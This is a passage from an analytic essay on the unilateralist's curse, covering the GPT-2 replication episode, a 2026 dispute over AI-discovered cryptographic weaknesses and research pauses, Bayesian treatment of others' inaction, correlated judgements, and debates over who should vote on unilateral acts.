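The *Progressive* case also shows that people can join the group without anyone telling them a secret. A discoverer can judge how likely this is by asking how unusual her own position is. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to trigger the reaction, which meant that a chain reaction might cause an enormous explosion. Other physicists were well placed to do the same experiment, so he assumed, correctly, that some of them were doing it.

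An early case of this kind in AI began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly fluent passages of text. OpenAI described the method and published a small version, but held back the largest one because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. That version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had trained a model of the same size by June, using computing power that Google provided free to researchers, and he announced that he would release it.

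Leahy changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He still doubted that GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he now thought that AI developers would one day build something very dangerous, and that they needed a norm of letting each other hold work back while they considered its safety. His replica also turned out to be considerably weaker than the original.

In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, released their own replica, made using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

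Within six months, the group able to release a model of this size had thus grown from one company's staff to include a student and two graduates. OpenAI had helped the group grow by announcing what was possible and explaining roughly how to do it. Leahy's restraint kept such a model from the public for two months at most. It could do more to protect the norm he cared about, because he avoided being the first to break it and the first breach does the most damage.

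Frontier models now cost far more than $50,000 to train, but people outside the leading companies no longer need to train their own. Several developers publish the weights of strong models, so many people gain an ability as soon as one of those models has it.

The time published models take to catch up with the leading companies' models gives a rough idea of how long a count of able agents stays accurate. Suppose an act requires an ability that only three companies' models have, and published models catch up in six months. The count may be three in December and many thousands by June, when anyone with the right hardware can run a comparable model. The delay is hard to predict, however, because comparing published models with the company models available to the public leaves out any stronger ones the companies haven't released, and broad test scores can't show when a published model will match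 a particular skill.

When the group is growing this fast, an agent often has to decide when to act as well as whether to. If somebody else will probably publish a method within six months, publishing it today mainly affects those six months, which defenders could otherwise use to prepare. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* makes a related point about campaigns. An agent who acts long before anyone else would has reason to suspect that she is acting too early, and this suspicion weakens the closer she gets to the time when she expects others to act.

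### The dispute over cryptography research

A dispute about AI and encryption in December 2026 was largely about who could make certain discoveries. Encryption protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand quantum computers. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

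The government reportedly wanted a pause in research as well as secrecy. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said that Anthropic had been on hold since October. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies agreed. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

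The group able to reveal a weakness differs from the group able to do research that might find one. Only people who know the details could reveal the existing findings, mainly some staff at the two companies and some officials. Any one of them could do so alone, so each has good reason to be cautious, and restricting access keeps the group small. But the companies could not hide from everyone else that there was something to find, because the NSA and US technology firms had already announced on 2 December that at least one important cryptographic protocol was weaker than experts had believed.

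Many more people could do the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories. Shafi Goldwasser is a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She welcomes coordination with security agencies and thinks researchers should be careful about how they disclose weaknesses in systems people are using. But she opposes slowing research itself, because cryptographers learn which systems to trust by trying hard to break them.

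The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the same objection to Reuters. He expects foreign AI companies to continue whatever research Americans have to stop, and said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the unnamed sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

The discoveries provide some evidence about the size of the group. Two companies found weaknesses within a few months of each other, which suggests that any developer with similar models could find some too. The evidence would be stronger if both had found the same weakness, but it is unclear from their statement whether they did. It would be weaker if only unreleased American models were good enough to find weaknesses, since the 90-day estimate might then understate how far behind other developers are.

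Supporters of a pause can accept that American companies aren't the only agents able to act. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. If theft is the quickest way for a rival to gain this ability, a pause helps because it leaves less to steal. If rivals can make the discoveries themselves, an American pause does little to delay them and leaves American defenders knowing less about their own weaknesses. The published reports don't give enough detail to show which is more likely.

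A pause would also only need to last until people have replaced the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and the critical ones sooner. If rivals were only ninety days behind in early December and could find the weaknesses unaided, they might do so by early March, before the two companies had finished. Many slower organisations would be exposed for longer. The comparison is rough, because a model that matches today's American models on general tests may still not find a particular mathematical weakness.

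If many laboratories can find a weakness, stopping research at three of them won't keep it hidden for long. But Goldwasser's argument doesn't show that one of the three may as well publish it. Publication would immediately give the weakness to thousands of people who could never have found it, before the defenders had finished their work. A researcher can consistently think that restraint matters because the group able to reveal the weakness today is small, even though the group able to discover it is too large to control.

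Before the NSA asked the three companies to pause, each decided for itself, so the most optimistic could set the pace. If all three comply, one agency decides for all of them, which removes the curse among American companies but not between countries. It also makes the agency a potential spoiler. If the research helps defenders more than attackers, an overcautious NSA could block useful work at three leading laboratories.

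According to Geo News, the NSA is considering further rules, including security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work and a requirement that the agency see significant code-breaking findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work. Clearances could therefore reduce the number of people able to leak a weakness, but also the number able to fix it.

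### Profit and rivalry

The agents able to act include companies and governments that may want very different things, but the basic model and the principle of conformity both concern agents who are trying to do good.

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* explains why shared goals matter. It treats the curse as a special case of a negative externality, which is harm that one party's action causes others. Externalities can also arise between parties who don't share goals, but the remedies for the curse may then fail. A factory owner who pollutes a river to save money won't stop when told that her neighbours consider the pollution harmful, because she already knew that.

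AI companies may be in a similar position. Suppose that the head of one company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and would like to spend another year on safety testing. If she waits, a rival may take her customers, and the world will face most of the same risk anyway. So she considers only the small extra risk that her own haste would add, and goes ahead without the extra year of testing. Her rivals reason in the same way, and each company's haste adds to the risk that the others treat as given. Her estimate of the risk may be accurate, so comparing it with her rivals' estimates won't slow her down, but an enforceable agreement that binds them all might.

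A less gloomy explanation for the speed of AI development is that company heads may think a catastrophe is unlikely, or may give great weight to benefits such as medical breakthroughs and higher incomes. They would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else, so they have a strong personal reason to avoid one. On this view, people disagree about facts and values and are not caught in a trap.

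Companies' lobbying can help tell the explanations apart. A company that feels trapped in a race should want international rules that slow everyone down, while one that is content with the pace should oppose them. But a company might also support such rules because they would burden its smaller competitors.

The curse arises when people honestly disagree about whether an act will do good, so showing that they disagree about the facts doesn't rule it out. If five companies estimate the danger of a new system and the one with the lowest estimate builds it, that company may well have underestimated the danger, even if it has no interest in profit. Disagreement about values is different. If one company cares more about curing diseases soon and another cares more about avoiding a small chance of disaster, they could agree on every fact and still make different choices. Neither has made an error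 that the principle of conformity could correct.

Agents who want profit or power still belong in any count of who might act. Suppose ten well-meaning organisations each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly carrying out a harmful act. The chance that at least one does so is 65 per cent. If greater caution cuts each organisation's chance to 1 per cent, the combined chance falls to 10 per cent. But if there is also a company with a 50 per cent chance of carrying out the act for profit, whatever the others think, the same caution only reduces the combined chance from 83 to 55 per cent. No amount of caution among the ten can bring it below 50 per cent without a law, a payment or some other change to the company's incentives.

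Motives are often hard to observe. Bostrom and colleagues discuss vetoes at the United Nations Security Council, where any one of the five permanent members can block most resolutions. They say some vetoes presumably reflect national interests, while others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that the resolution would have impeded peace talks. A government could give that reason sincerely or as cover for its own interests.

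An agent's motives can also differ between actions. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers, and either might release a model sooner because the other is about to. But both depend on encryption that they are now hurrying to replace, and neither has an obvious commercial reason to help others break it. The shared-goals condition could therefore hold fairly well when they decide whether to reveal a cryptographic weakness, but badly when they decide when to release their next models.

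## When the inaction of others is evidence

Someone who has worked out who else could take an act will often notice that none of them has. People who urge restraint treat this as a warning, because somebody would surely have done it by now if it were a good idea. The warning can be useful, since even experienced people can overlook what others' behaviour reveals. *Cursed Rationalizability* cites an experiment in which managers of construction firms, despite their experience of real bidding, fell for the winner's curse in the laboratory just as students did. But people can also read too much into inaction, especially when most of those who did nothing had never considered the act.

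### Why people hold back

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to weigh inaction. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, apply it to people who stay silent when asked a question. For people who do nothing, it becomes

odds that the act is harmful, after = odds before × (chance of inaction if harmful ÷ chance of inaction if good).

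Other people's inaction is evidence against an act only if they would have been more likely to take it had it been good. Young and colleagues illustrate this with Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small to detect from Earth. The lack of sightings isn't evidence against the teapot, because nobody would have seen it even if it were there. For inaction to be evidence, the others must have considered the act, been free to take it and shared the would-be actor's goal. Each refusal counts in full only if they also judged the act separately.

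A person's inaction is evidence against an act only if they considered it. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) contains a parallel. The absence of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, but only for someone who has looked. A person who stays indoors will see no tracks either way. Similarly, a person who never thought of starting a campaign would have done nothing whether the campaign was good or bad.

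She must also have considered the act in roughly its present circumstances. Rotblat at first vowed to tell no one about his 1939 discovery because he thought it a threat to mankind. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he changed his mind and told his colleagues when war broke out, since the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Another physicist's decision to keep quiet in peacetime would have been weak evidence about what to do once the war had begun.

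Stephens also imagines a friend at the cabin who always covers up bear tracks. Looking is then useless, because the snow will be clear whether or not a bear has come. Inaction is similarly uninformative when people aren't free to act. An employee bound by a secrecy agreement, a researcher afraid of losing her job and a parent without a free evening may all fail to do something they think is excellent. Smaller obstacles weaken the evidence without destroying it. Even people who could easily act may hold back to avoid blame, as some participants did in the experiments by Lewis and colleagues. Their refusal shows that the act was risky for them, but not that it would harm others.

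If the others have different goals, their inaction may reflect only their own interests. A company may not publish its safety tests because it expects publication to hurt its sales, even if it thinks publication would help the public. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that people who all want the public to be safe can also differ in how much risk they will accept. A cautious person may decline an act that she and a bolder colleague both expect to do good on average.

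The would-be actor must also be right that nobody has acted, since some projects are deliberately kept secret. A donor who pays leading mathematicians to work on AI safety may have good reason not to announce it, so a second donor with the same idea could wrongly conclude that others had considered it and decided against it.

People can make allowances of this kind when they have the relevant facts. Young and colleagues gave 325 British participants short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about the government's tax reforms. When the question was whether the reforms had made the nation richer, participants took the politician's silence as a sign that they hadn't. They drew a stronger conclusion if the politician was the finance minister than if she was a junior member of the governing party who might not know. Across eight versions of the story, a Bayesian model accounted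 for 98 per cent of the variation in the average answers. In disputes about unilateral action, however, it is often unclear which of the silent people are likely to know the relevant facts.

### A hundred people and four refusals

Suppose an engineer is 80 per cent confident that a public campaign on AI risk would do good. A hundred other people might have started the same campaign, but none has. Ten of them considered it. Six could not have gone ahead whatever they thought, because their employers forbade it or they had no time. The other four were free to start it but declined because they judged it harmful.

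Suppose also that each of the four shares the engineer's goal, judges independently and is right 60 per cent of the time. Each would decline a harmful campaign 60 per cent of the time and a good one 40 per cent of the time, so each refusal multiplies the odds of harm by 1.5. Four refusals multiply them by 1.5⁴, or about 5, which lowers the engineer's odds in favour of the campaign from 4:1 to about 4:5.

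| Whose inaction she treats as a refusal | Odds of harm multiplied by | Her confidence that the campaign is good |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1 | 80% |
| The four who considered it and were free | 5 | 44% |
| All ten who considered it | 58 | 6% |
| All hundred who could have acted | 400 million billion | practically zero |

The four real refusals are enough to change her decision if she wants at least an even chance of doing good. If she counts all hundred, no argument for the campaign could outweigh them, even though ninety have never considered it.

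A few refusals can still be strong evidence if they come from people with good judgement. If the four were right 75 per cent of the time, their refusals alone would bring the engineer's confidence down to 5 per cent. The inaction of the six who weren't free is not evidence, but she can ask them what they think. If each is right 60 per cent of the time and all six favour the campaign, her confidence goes up to 90 per cent.

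In practice she probably won't know that there were exactly four. Suppose she knows only that each of the hundred had a 4 per cent chance of having both considered the campaign and been free to start it. The expected number is still four, but her confidence falls only to 64 per cent, instead of 44, because the absence of a campaign makes it more likely that fewer than four people were in a position to refuse.

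A norm of restraint weakens the evidence further. If the four had followed the principle of conformity by holding back half the time when they judged the campaign good, their inaction would reduce her confidence only to 70 per cent. If they always held back, their inaction would be no evidence at all, like the permanent silence of the scientists in *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*. As more people heed warnings about the curse, others can learn less from their inaction.

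### Judgements that err together

The four refusals count in full only if the four people judged independently. If they all took their view from the same colleague, the refusals count as one, and the engineer's confidence falls only to 73 per cent.

A comment in an online debate about the curse makes this point with an imaginary religion. Nine-tenths of a population believe in Religion X and all take their opinion on some topic from Guru Z. On a naive view of the curse, anyone who acts as Guru Z recommends has the majority's support, and anyone who acts against that advice is a unilateralist. Yet the other tenth, who worship many different gods and follow many different gurus, all think Guru Z is wrong.

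In a population of a hundred, the ninety believers in Guru Z supply one judgement between them, and the other ten people supply one each. If these eleven judgements are independent and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the odds are about 38 to 1 that the ten are right. Guru Z would have to be right more than 98 per cent of the time to outweigh them.

The example works only if the minority is as varied as the comment describes. If the ten reject Guru Z's opinion because they all dislike Religion X, they too may be repeating a single judgement. The believers' trust may also be some evidence if they chose the guru for a good record on this topic. A would-be actor who dismisses a majority as followers therefore needs to ask where her own supporters got their views.

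People can err together without following a leader. *group biases in long term policy design* describes research showing that measurements of physical constants gradually approached the true values, but leaned towards the values scientists accepted at the time. This is probably because scientists look harder for mistakes when a result seems implausible. On average, the actual errors were twice as large as the scientists had estimated. Researchers considering a public campaign may err together in a similar way if they recheck their reasoning only when it leads to an unpopular conclusion.

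Survey statisticians face a related problem when they interview several people from the same village, whose answers tend to be alike. If N estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation r, their average is as reliable as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent estimates. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With r = 0.1, a hundred judgements carry the weight of about nine. Averaging cancels the errors peculiar to each person but leaves the error they share, so even a million judgements would never count for more than ten.

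| Number of judgements | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Nobody has measured r, the correlation between people's opinions, for campaigning or leaking, but it could easily be well above 0.1 among people who read the same forums and work for the same few organisations. At 0.3, polling a hundred of them would be little better than polling four. Finding one person who reached her view by a different route might then be more useful than polling the other ninety-six.

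The formula concerns the average judgement, but the curse depends on the most optimistic one. In the earlier bell-curve model, if an act is worth −2, a hundred independent agents have a 90 per cent chance of including somebody who goes ahead. With a correlation of 0.1, the chance is about 77 per cent, while nine independent agents would have only a 19 per cent chance. The same hundred people can therefore count as nine when someone weighs their collective opinion, but as far more than nine when she estimates how likely one of them is to act rashly.

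Agreement is also more informative when people think independently. The comment about Guru Z mentions a technique from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who becomes more confident in a conclusion when forecasters who don't usually agree both reach it. A group that discourages its members from even thinking that the majority is wrong will have few such forecasters, which makes the group opinion they are supposed to defer to less informative.

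### A warning that almost anybody could shout

An explainer on the curse, written for the effective altruism movement, gives the example of shouting from the mountaintops that AI is going to kill everyone. Its author observes that almost anybody could do this, but says the effective altruism community currently doesn't, for reasons including that it makes the community look weird and doesn't clearly help to make AI safe. The author concludes from this that everybody else has also had the idea and has mostly decided against it.

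The group changes between the first step and the second. Most of the world's adults could shout a warning, which affects how likely it is that somebody will. But the people whose restraint the author cites belong to one small movement, and their restraint may be evidence about whether shouting is wise. The conclusion about "everybody else" combines the size of the large group with the considered judgement of the small one. A dentist who has never thought of warning her patients about AI hasn't decided against it, so her silence isn't evidence that warning them would be unwise.

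One reason to keep quiet, that speaking out could make the movement look weird, also applies less to a trade unionist or a priest with no connection to it. Their warnings might do other kinds of harm, but the movement's restraint isn't evidence of that.

The best defence of the argument is that this community had thought about the question more than anyone else. If only people who have considered an act can provide evidence by declining it, it makes sense to look at the group that considered it most. A few hundred people who have spent years on AI risk may well know more about the effects of a public warning than millions who have spent none. Elsewhere in the explainer, the author also advises would-be actors to find out why others have held back, and allows that those others may not have thought much about the act or may be better suited to other work.

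This defence works only if the argument relies on the small group from the start. Members of that group share friends, funders and reading, so their judgements are probably correlated. They may also know much more about AI than about how the public responds to alarming news. Their restraint is still evidence, perhaps worth several independent opinions, and an outsider planning a campaign would be foolish to ignore it. But they have given their reasons, so she can examine those directly, and if she finds that one doesn't apply to her, it matters little how many people held it.

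### One button or a thousand

An act can be unilateral, in the sense that one person does it alone, without being subject to the unilateralist's curse. A comment on an essay criticising the effective altruism movement illustrates this with two imaginary cases. In the first, a thousand thoughtful people each have a button that would make all mosquitoes disappear, and each knows about the others. In the second, only one person has a button. Whoever presses a button acts alone in both cases, but the curse arises only in the first, where she has to ask why the other 999 haven't pressed theirs.

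The example of the thousand button owners is designed to meet most of the conditions for inaction to count as evidence. Each owner has a button, knows what it does and can press it without giving anything up. But if they had received their buttons a minute ago, most might still be deciding whether to press them.

The commenter was answering an essay's charge of hypocrisy. The essay complained that ordinary members of the movement had to beware of the curse and build consensus, while Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the movement, could give $30 million to OpenAI on its own judgement. The commenter replied that the foundation's main donor was almost the only person in a position to make such a grant, since hardly any other billionaire approached philanthropy in the same way. But many people could have founded an AI advocacy group with inflammatory tactics, and nobody had,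 so the commenter argued that a would-be founder should take their inaction into account.

The distinction is sound, but the commenter applies a stricter test to one case than to the other. The donor has a button only "in the sense of having considered the option and having the money", which leaves out other rich people who never thought of the grant. The would-be founder, however, must count everyone who could have started the group, even those who never thought of it. By the donor's test, she could ignore activists who never considered starting the group. She might then find that only a handful of people had refused, or that she had almost as few peers as the donor.

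A person who is wrong one time in ten is still wrong that often when she owns the only button, and she can't learn of a mistake by seeing other owners hold back. But people without buttons may know a good deal about mosquitoes, and she can ask them before she presses hers.

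## Whose judgement should decide: the able, the competent or the affected

The owner of the mosquito button can ask other people what they know and still make the decision herself. Under the principle of conformity, she may have to let a group decide instead. She then needs to know who belongs to the group, and the people who could press a button aren't the only candidates.

### Letting a group decide

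Bostrom and colleagues propose three norms for agents who can't settle their disagreement by talking:

- Defer to existing institutions, such as laws and customs, if the curse would disappear when everyone did so.
- Promote a majority vote among those able to carry out the act, abide by the result and encourage others to do the same.
- Imagine such a vote, and bring about the outcome only if a majority would be in favour.

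The institutions need not have legal force. In the early 2000s, some people thought two studies could help makers of biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for information prone to misuse and to seek outside advice on whether to publish them. People may already accept such institutions, which would make this norm easier to adopt than a new one. But an institution can be biased, and for some acts no suitable institution exists.

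A majority vote removes the bias towards action because the result depends on the median estimate instead of the highest. With five agents, an act wins a majority only if the third-highest estimate is above zero, so one wildly optimistic agent can't carry the vote alone. In the bell-curve model, an act worth −1 goes ahead 58 per cent of the time if each of the five acts on her own estimate, and 3 per cent of the time if they vote. The vote wrongly rejects an act worth +1 equally often.

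However, the tallest-agent norm would also remove the bias, because only one estimate would count. The curse therefore gives no reason to prefer one electorate to another, as long as every agent able to act abides by the result. The choice has to depend on who is likely to judge the act correctly and who has a right to decide, and these may be different people.

In their 2016 article, Bostrom and colleagues consider four changes to a vote among the able agents, without settling on any. The vote could also include people whom the act would affect, people competent to evaluate it, and people who never became able to do it because they thought it wrong. It could exclude able agents who won't accept the result. Their 2013 working paper included all of these changes except the competence criterion.

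### The able are a biased sample

A vote among the able agents is convenient, since they are the ones who must abide by it, but many of them may have acquired the means to act because they favoured the action. Suppose sixty laboratories consider a technique that would do harm. Twelve judge it beneficial and buy the equipment. Of the forty-eight that judge it harmful, six already own the equipment for other work. The eighteen able laboratories would approve the technique by twelve votes to six, although all sixty would have rejected it by forty-eight to twelve.

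Adding the forty-two laboratories that declined to buy the equipment corrects the result here because every supporter could afford it, but the same method could overcorrect in other cases. If thirty-six of the sixty laboratories favoured a technique but only ten of those supporters could pay for it, adding the twenty-four opponents would produce a vote of twenty-four to ten against, even though most of the sixty favoured it. A fairer sample would include everyone who seriously assessed the idea, whether or not they then acquired the means to act on it, but such a list is much harder to compile than a list of able agents. A vote among the heads of AI companies on whether to build a more powerful system would also leave out opponents if other people had stayed out of the industry because they considered such systems too dangerous.

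The 2013 paper also warns that the principle could strengthen groups that are already powerful. In one example, any boss in a criminal cartel can destroy it by withdrawing. If the bosses believe they are serving the common good and defer to their own majority, the cartel survives, and the people it harms have no vote. The paper raises a similar worry about Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, because most others with access presumably saw no public benefit in a leak.

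The argument for excluding some able agents uses an example in which five nations could each carry out a project to change the world's climate. Four agree to vote and abide by the result. The fifth wants to vote too but will carry out the project whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it might be unfair for the fifth nation to influence the others' decisions without giving up any of its own freedom, and that excluding it might encourage nations to accept such votes.

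In this example, exclusion can't prevent the project, because the fifth nation will carry it out anyway. Exclusion could do more good if the nations announced in advance that only those that promise to abide by the result may vote. Even then, a nation that cares more about the project than about having a say in the others' decisions has only a weak incentive to make that promise.

### Who judges competence

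A competence test is meant to make the group's verdict more accurate. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, explains that it suits an epistemic view of democracy, on which voting is valuable because it tends to produce correct decisions. The argument relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. When voters judge independently, a larger electorate makes the majority more reliable if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable if each is more likely to be wrong.

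Small differences in competence therefore have large effects. If five experts are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority will be right 94 per cent of the time. If 1,001 members of the public are each right 55 per cent of the time, their majority will be right more than 99 per cent of the time, but if each is right only 45 per cent of the time, it will almost always be wrong. Nobody knows whether members of the public would be right more than half the time about whether a particular leak or campaign would do good. The calculation also assumes that voters judge independently, but people who follow the same commentator do not.

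Somebody also has to decide what counts as competence. Of the twenty safety researchers who discussed a public campaign to halt AI development, seventeen were opposed. If competence means having published research on AI safety, they may be the only voters. If it includes experience of running campaigns, twenty organisers might join them, eighteen of whom are in favour, and the campaign would win by twenty-one votes to nineteen. Both tests are reasonable, since the dispute concerns both the dangers of AI and how people would respond to a campaign. But anyone who knows how the two groups lean can pick the test that produces the result they want.

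Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, treats choosing a competence standard as itself a boundary problem. He notes that countries often use age as a rough proxy for political competence. There is no comparably accepted proxy for competence at judging unilateral acts. A record of accurate predictions about similar acts would be a better test than a job title, because it doesn't depend on whether the assessor agrees with the person's opinions. But few people have made enough such predictions to be assessed this way.

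People deciding which values AI systems should follow face the same choice between experts and the affected public. One method, constitutional AI, trains a model to follow a written list of principles. As *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out, developers could derive the list from ethical theories or ask everyone affected to write it. The training method works with either, just as majority voting works with any electorate.

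### Who counts as affected

To show why affected people might deserve a vote, Bostrom and colleagues imagine three agents who could carry out an act that would affect millions of others. Two agents favour it, but almost all the people affected think it would do more harm than good. Letting the agents decide by a two-to-one vote seems wrong because, under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it.

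Arrhenius supports the principle with an example about nuclear testing. The US government must choose between a test site in Nevada, where fallout would harm only Americans, and one near the border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico. It holds a referendum, and American voters choose the border. Even if the government counted every vote correctly, the people in Mexico who would suffer had no vote.

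To apply the principle, someone has to identify the affected people. This is the boundary problem of deciding who belongs to the group that votes. Frederick Whelan, whose 1983 paper Arrhenius quotes at length, argued that democracy can't solve it. If the affected must vote on who counts as affected, another vote must first determine who may take part in that vote, and so on without end. Whelan also objected that each decision would need a different electorate.

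Arrhenius replies that nobody needs to vote on who is affected, because people can find out by studying the act's consequences and working out which interests matter. If somebody insists on a vote, the regress ends once everybody is included. He also sees the principle as an ideal for comparing procedures, so it can be useful even when nobody can follow it exactly.

His reply is less helpful to an agent deciding alone. She can investigate who would be affected without holding a vote, but she has to rely on her own forecast of the act's effects, which is often what the others dispute. If she wrongly expects an act to harm no bystanders, she will leave them out of the electorate, and they won't be able to correct her mistake.

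Robert Goodin raised a further difficulty in 2007 that better forecasts wouldn't remove. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, explains it with a choice between two options, one that would affect only A and another that would affect only B. If only those affected by the chosen option may vote, nobody can identify the voters until the decision has been made. Both A and B have something at stake, so the principle should cover everyone who might be affected by any available option. But any dollar or hour spent on one project could have gone to another that helped somebody else. Goodin accepts that, in principle, this would mean giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

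The campaign to halt AI development has the same difficulty. If it succeeds, it may affect patients waiting for drugs that AI would have helped discover, as well as everyone it might save from a disaster. If it fails, it may affect hardly anyone outside the AI industry and its critics. The organiser would have to know what the campaign will achieve to draw up a narrow list of people to consult.

Goodin admits that a worldwide vote on everything is impractical and suggests looking for arrangements that come close. Lagerspetz objects that the principle doesn't determine which arrangement comes closest. A national vote isn't necessarily the next best choice if a vote of all humanity is impossible, because the reasons against a global vote may also count against a national one.

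A chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) offers a possible measure, arguing that neighbours have had good reason to vote together because their dealings are frequent, wide-ranging, deep and reasonably certain to occur. It argues that people far away who now have dealings of that kind should have votes too, perhaps only on the types of law that regularly affect them. This measure suits continuing relationships better than a single leak or software release, which may affect strangers once and very deeply.

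Including too many people can also be a problem. Lagerspetz describes a decision that affects a thousand people, but on which a million unaffected people can vote. Goodin expects the million to vote at random if they have no interests at stake, so their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that real people also vote on trivial interests and old prejudices.

Even random votes wouldn't cancel out exactly: with a million coin-toss votes, one side typically wins by several hundred. If the thousand affected people were unanimous, the random votes would overrule them about 16 per cent of the time. If the thousand were split 600 to 400, the random votes would reverse their decision about 42 per cent of the time.

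One remedy, which Angell and Huseby examine in *The All Affected Principle*, is to give more weight to the votes of those with more at stake. This would help the thousand, but somebody would have to measure the stakes. A would-be actor who underestimates the harm to bystanders could then give their votes very little weight instead of leaving them out.

Other critics doubt that being affected is enough to entitle someone to a vote. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, observes that a hiring decision matters greatly to the applicants, yet nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can demand that the committee give their interests due consideration, which is different from a right to take part. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) notes that a rejected suitor has no vote on whom the other person marries. It argues that affected interests bear more often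 on how a decision should be made than on who should make it.

If these critics are right, the three agents in the earlier example could make the decision themselves, as long as they properly considered its effects on the millions. That is easier to arrange than a vote of millions, but it wouldn't remove the curse, so the three would still need a way to reach a single decision.

Miller thinks that having to obey a decision is usually a better basis for a vote than being affected by it. This works fairly well for laws, but it helps little with a leak or a protest, which can harm people without requiring them to obey anything. *Who Should Decide?* concludes that no general principle identifies the right electorate, because the answer depends on the values at stake and on what is practical. Who should decide on a unilateral act therefore depends partly on what people disagree about. Competence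 deserves more weight if they disagree mainly about whether a published method would help attackers. If they agree about the effects but disagree about who should bear a known harm, those who would bear it have a stronger claim to decide.

### Voters who cannot learn the facts

A wide vote on whether to release information is impossible if the voters would need that information to decide. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues return to the airborne form of HIV, which only a few experts know how to make. The public has a great deal at stake but can't judge the danger without knowing more about the method, and telling everyone would amount to publishing it.

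They suggest that the experts imagine a world where outsiders already know the method, and ask whether a majority there would vote to release it in the actual world, where few people know it. The vote has to be about the actual world because publishing the method would change nothing in the imagined one.

Such a vote is hard to imagine accurately. An expert must guess what millions of people would think after learning about something they have never heard of, and she may assume they would share her own opinion. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this problem in their third norm, the imagined vote among able agents, but expect the norm to reduce the curse even when agents overestimate how many others agree with them, provided that the most enthusiastic agents realise they are unusually optimistic.

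The calculation in the table shows how much depends on that condition. In it, each able agent has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly favouring a harmful act, and she goes ahead only if she also wrongly imagines that a majority would agree with her. The agents make their mistakes independently.

| Supporters who wrongly imagine a majority in favour | Harmful act happens with 10 able agents | Harmful act happens with 100 able agents |
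|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | over 99% |
| Half | 40% | over 99% |
| One in five | 18% | 87% |
| One in fifty | 2% | 18% |

If every supporter assumes that the majority shares her view, the imagined vote holds no one back. If only one in five supporters makes that mistake, the imagined vote helps a great deal in a group of ten but much less in a group of a hundred. Each agent estimates the group's support for the action separately, so the one who overestimates it most can decide the outcome. A real vote avoids this problem because everyone sees the same result.

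The table may even understate the risk, because it leaves out the possibility that opponents of an act also make the mistake. They could do so because the norm, taken literally, requires an agent who thinks an act harmful to carry it out if she expects a majority to favour it.

To make her guess less dependent on her own opinion, an agent can write down how she expects people with different interests to vote, and ask a colleague who opposes the act to do the same separately. If each predicts a vote that matches their own opinion, neither prediction is much use. Opinion surveys can help when the facts are public, but she can't survey people about a secret method.

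Experts could also let a few outsiders see the secret, as the journals did when they sought outside advice. Nine trustworthy outsiders can hold a real vote, though they may not represent the public well. Each of them could also leak the method. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the risk of at least one leak would be about 9 per cent. A small panel therefore makes sense when the experts are very unsure what outsiders would think and can choose readers who are much less likely than that to leak the method.

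Even an accurate imagined vote doesn't give the public a say. Lagerspetz stresses that the all-affected principle concerns a right to take part, and nobody takes part in an imagined vote. Imagining one may still help an expert judge what the public would want, but she can't claim the public's permission.

### Widening the group in two directions

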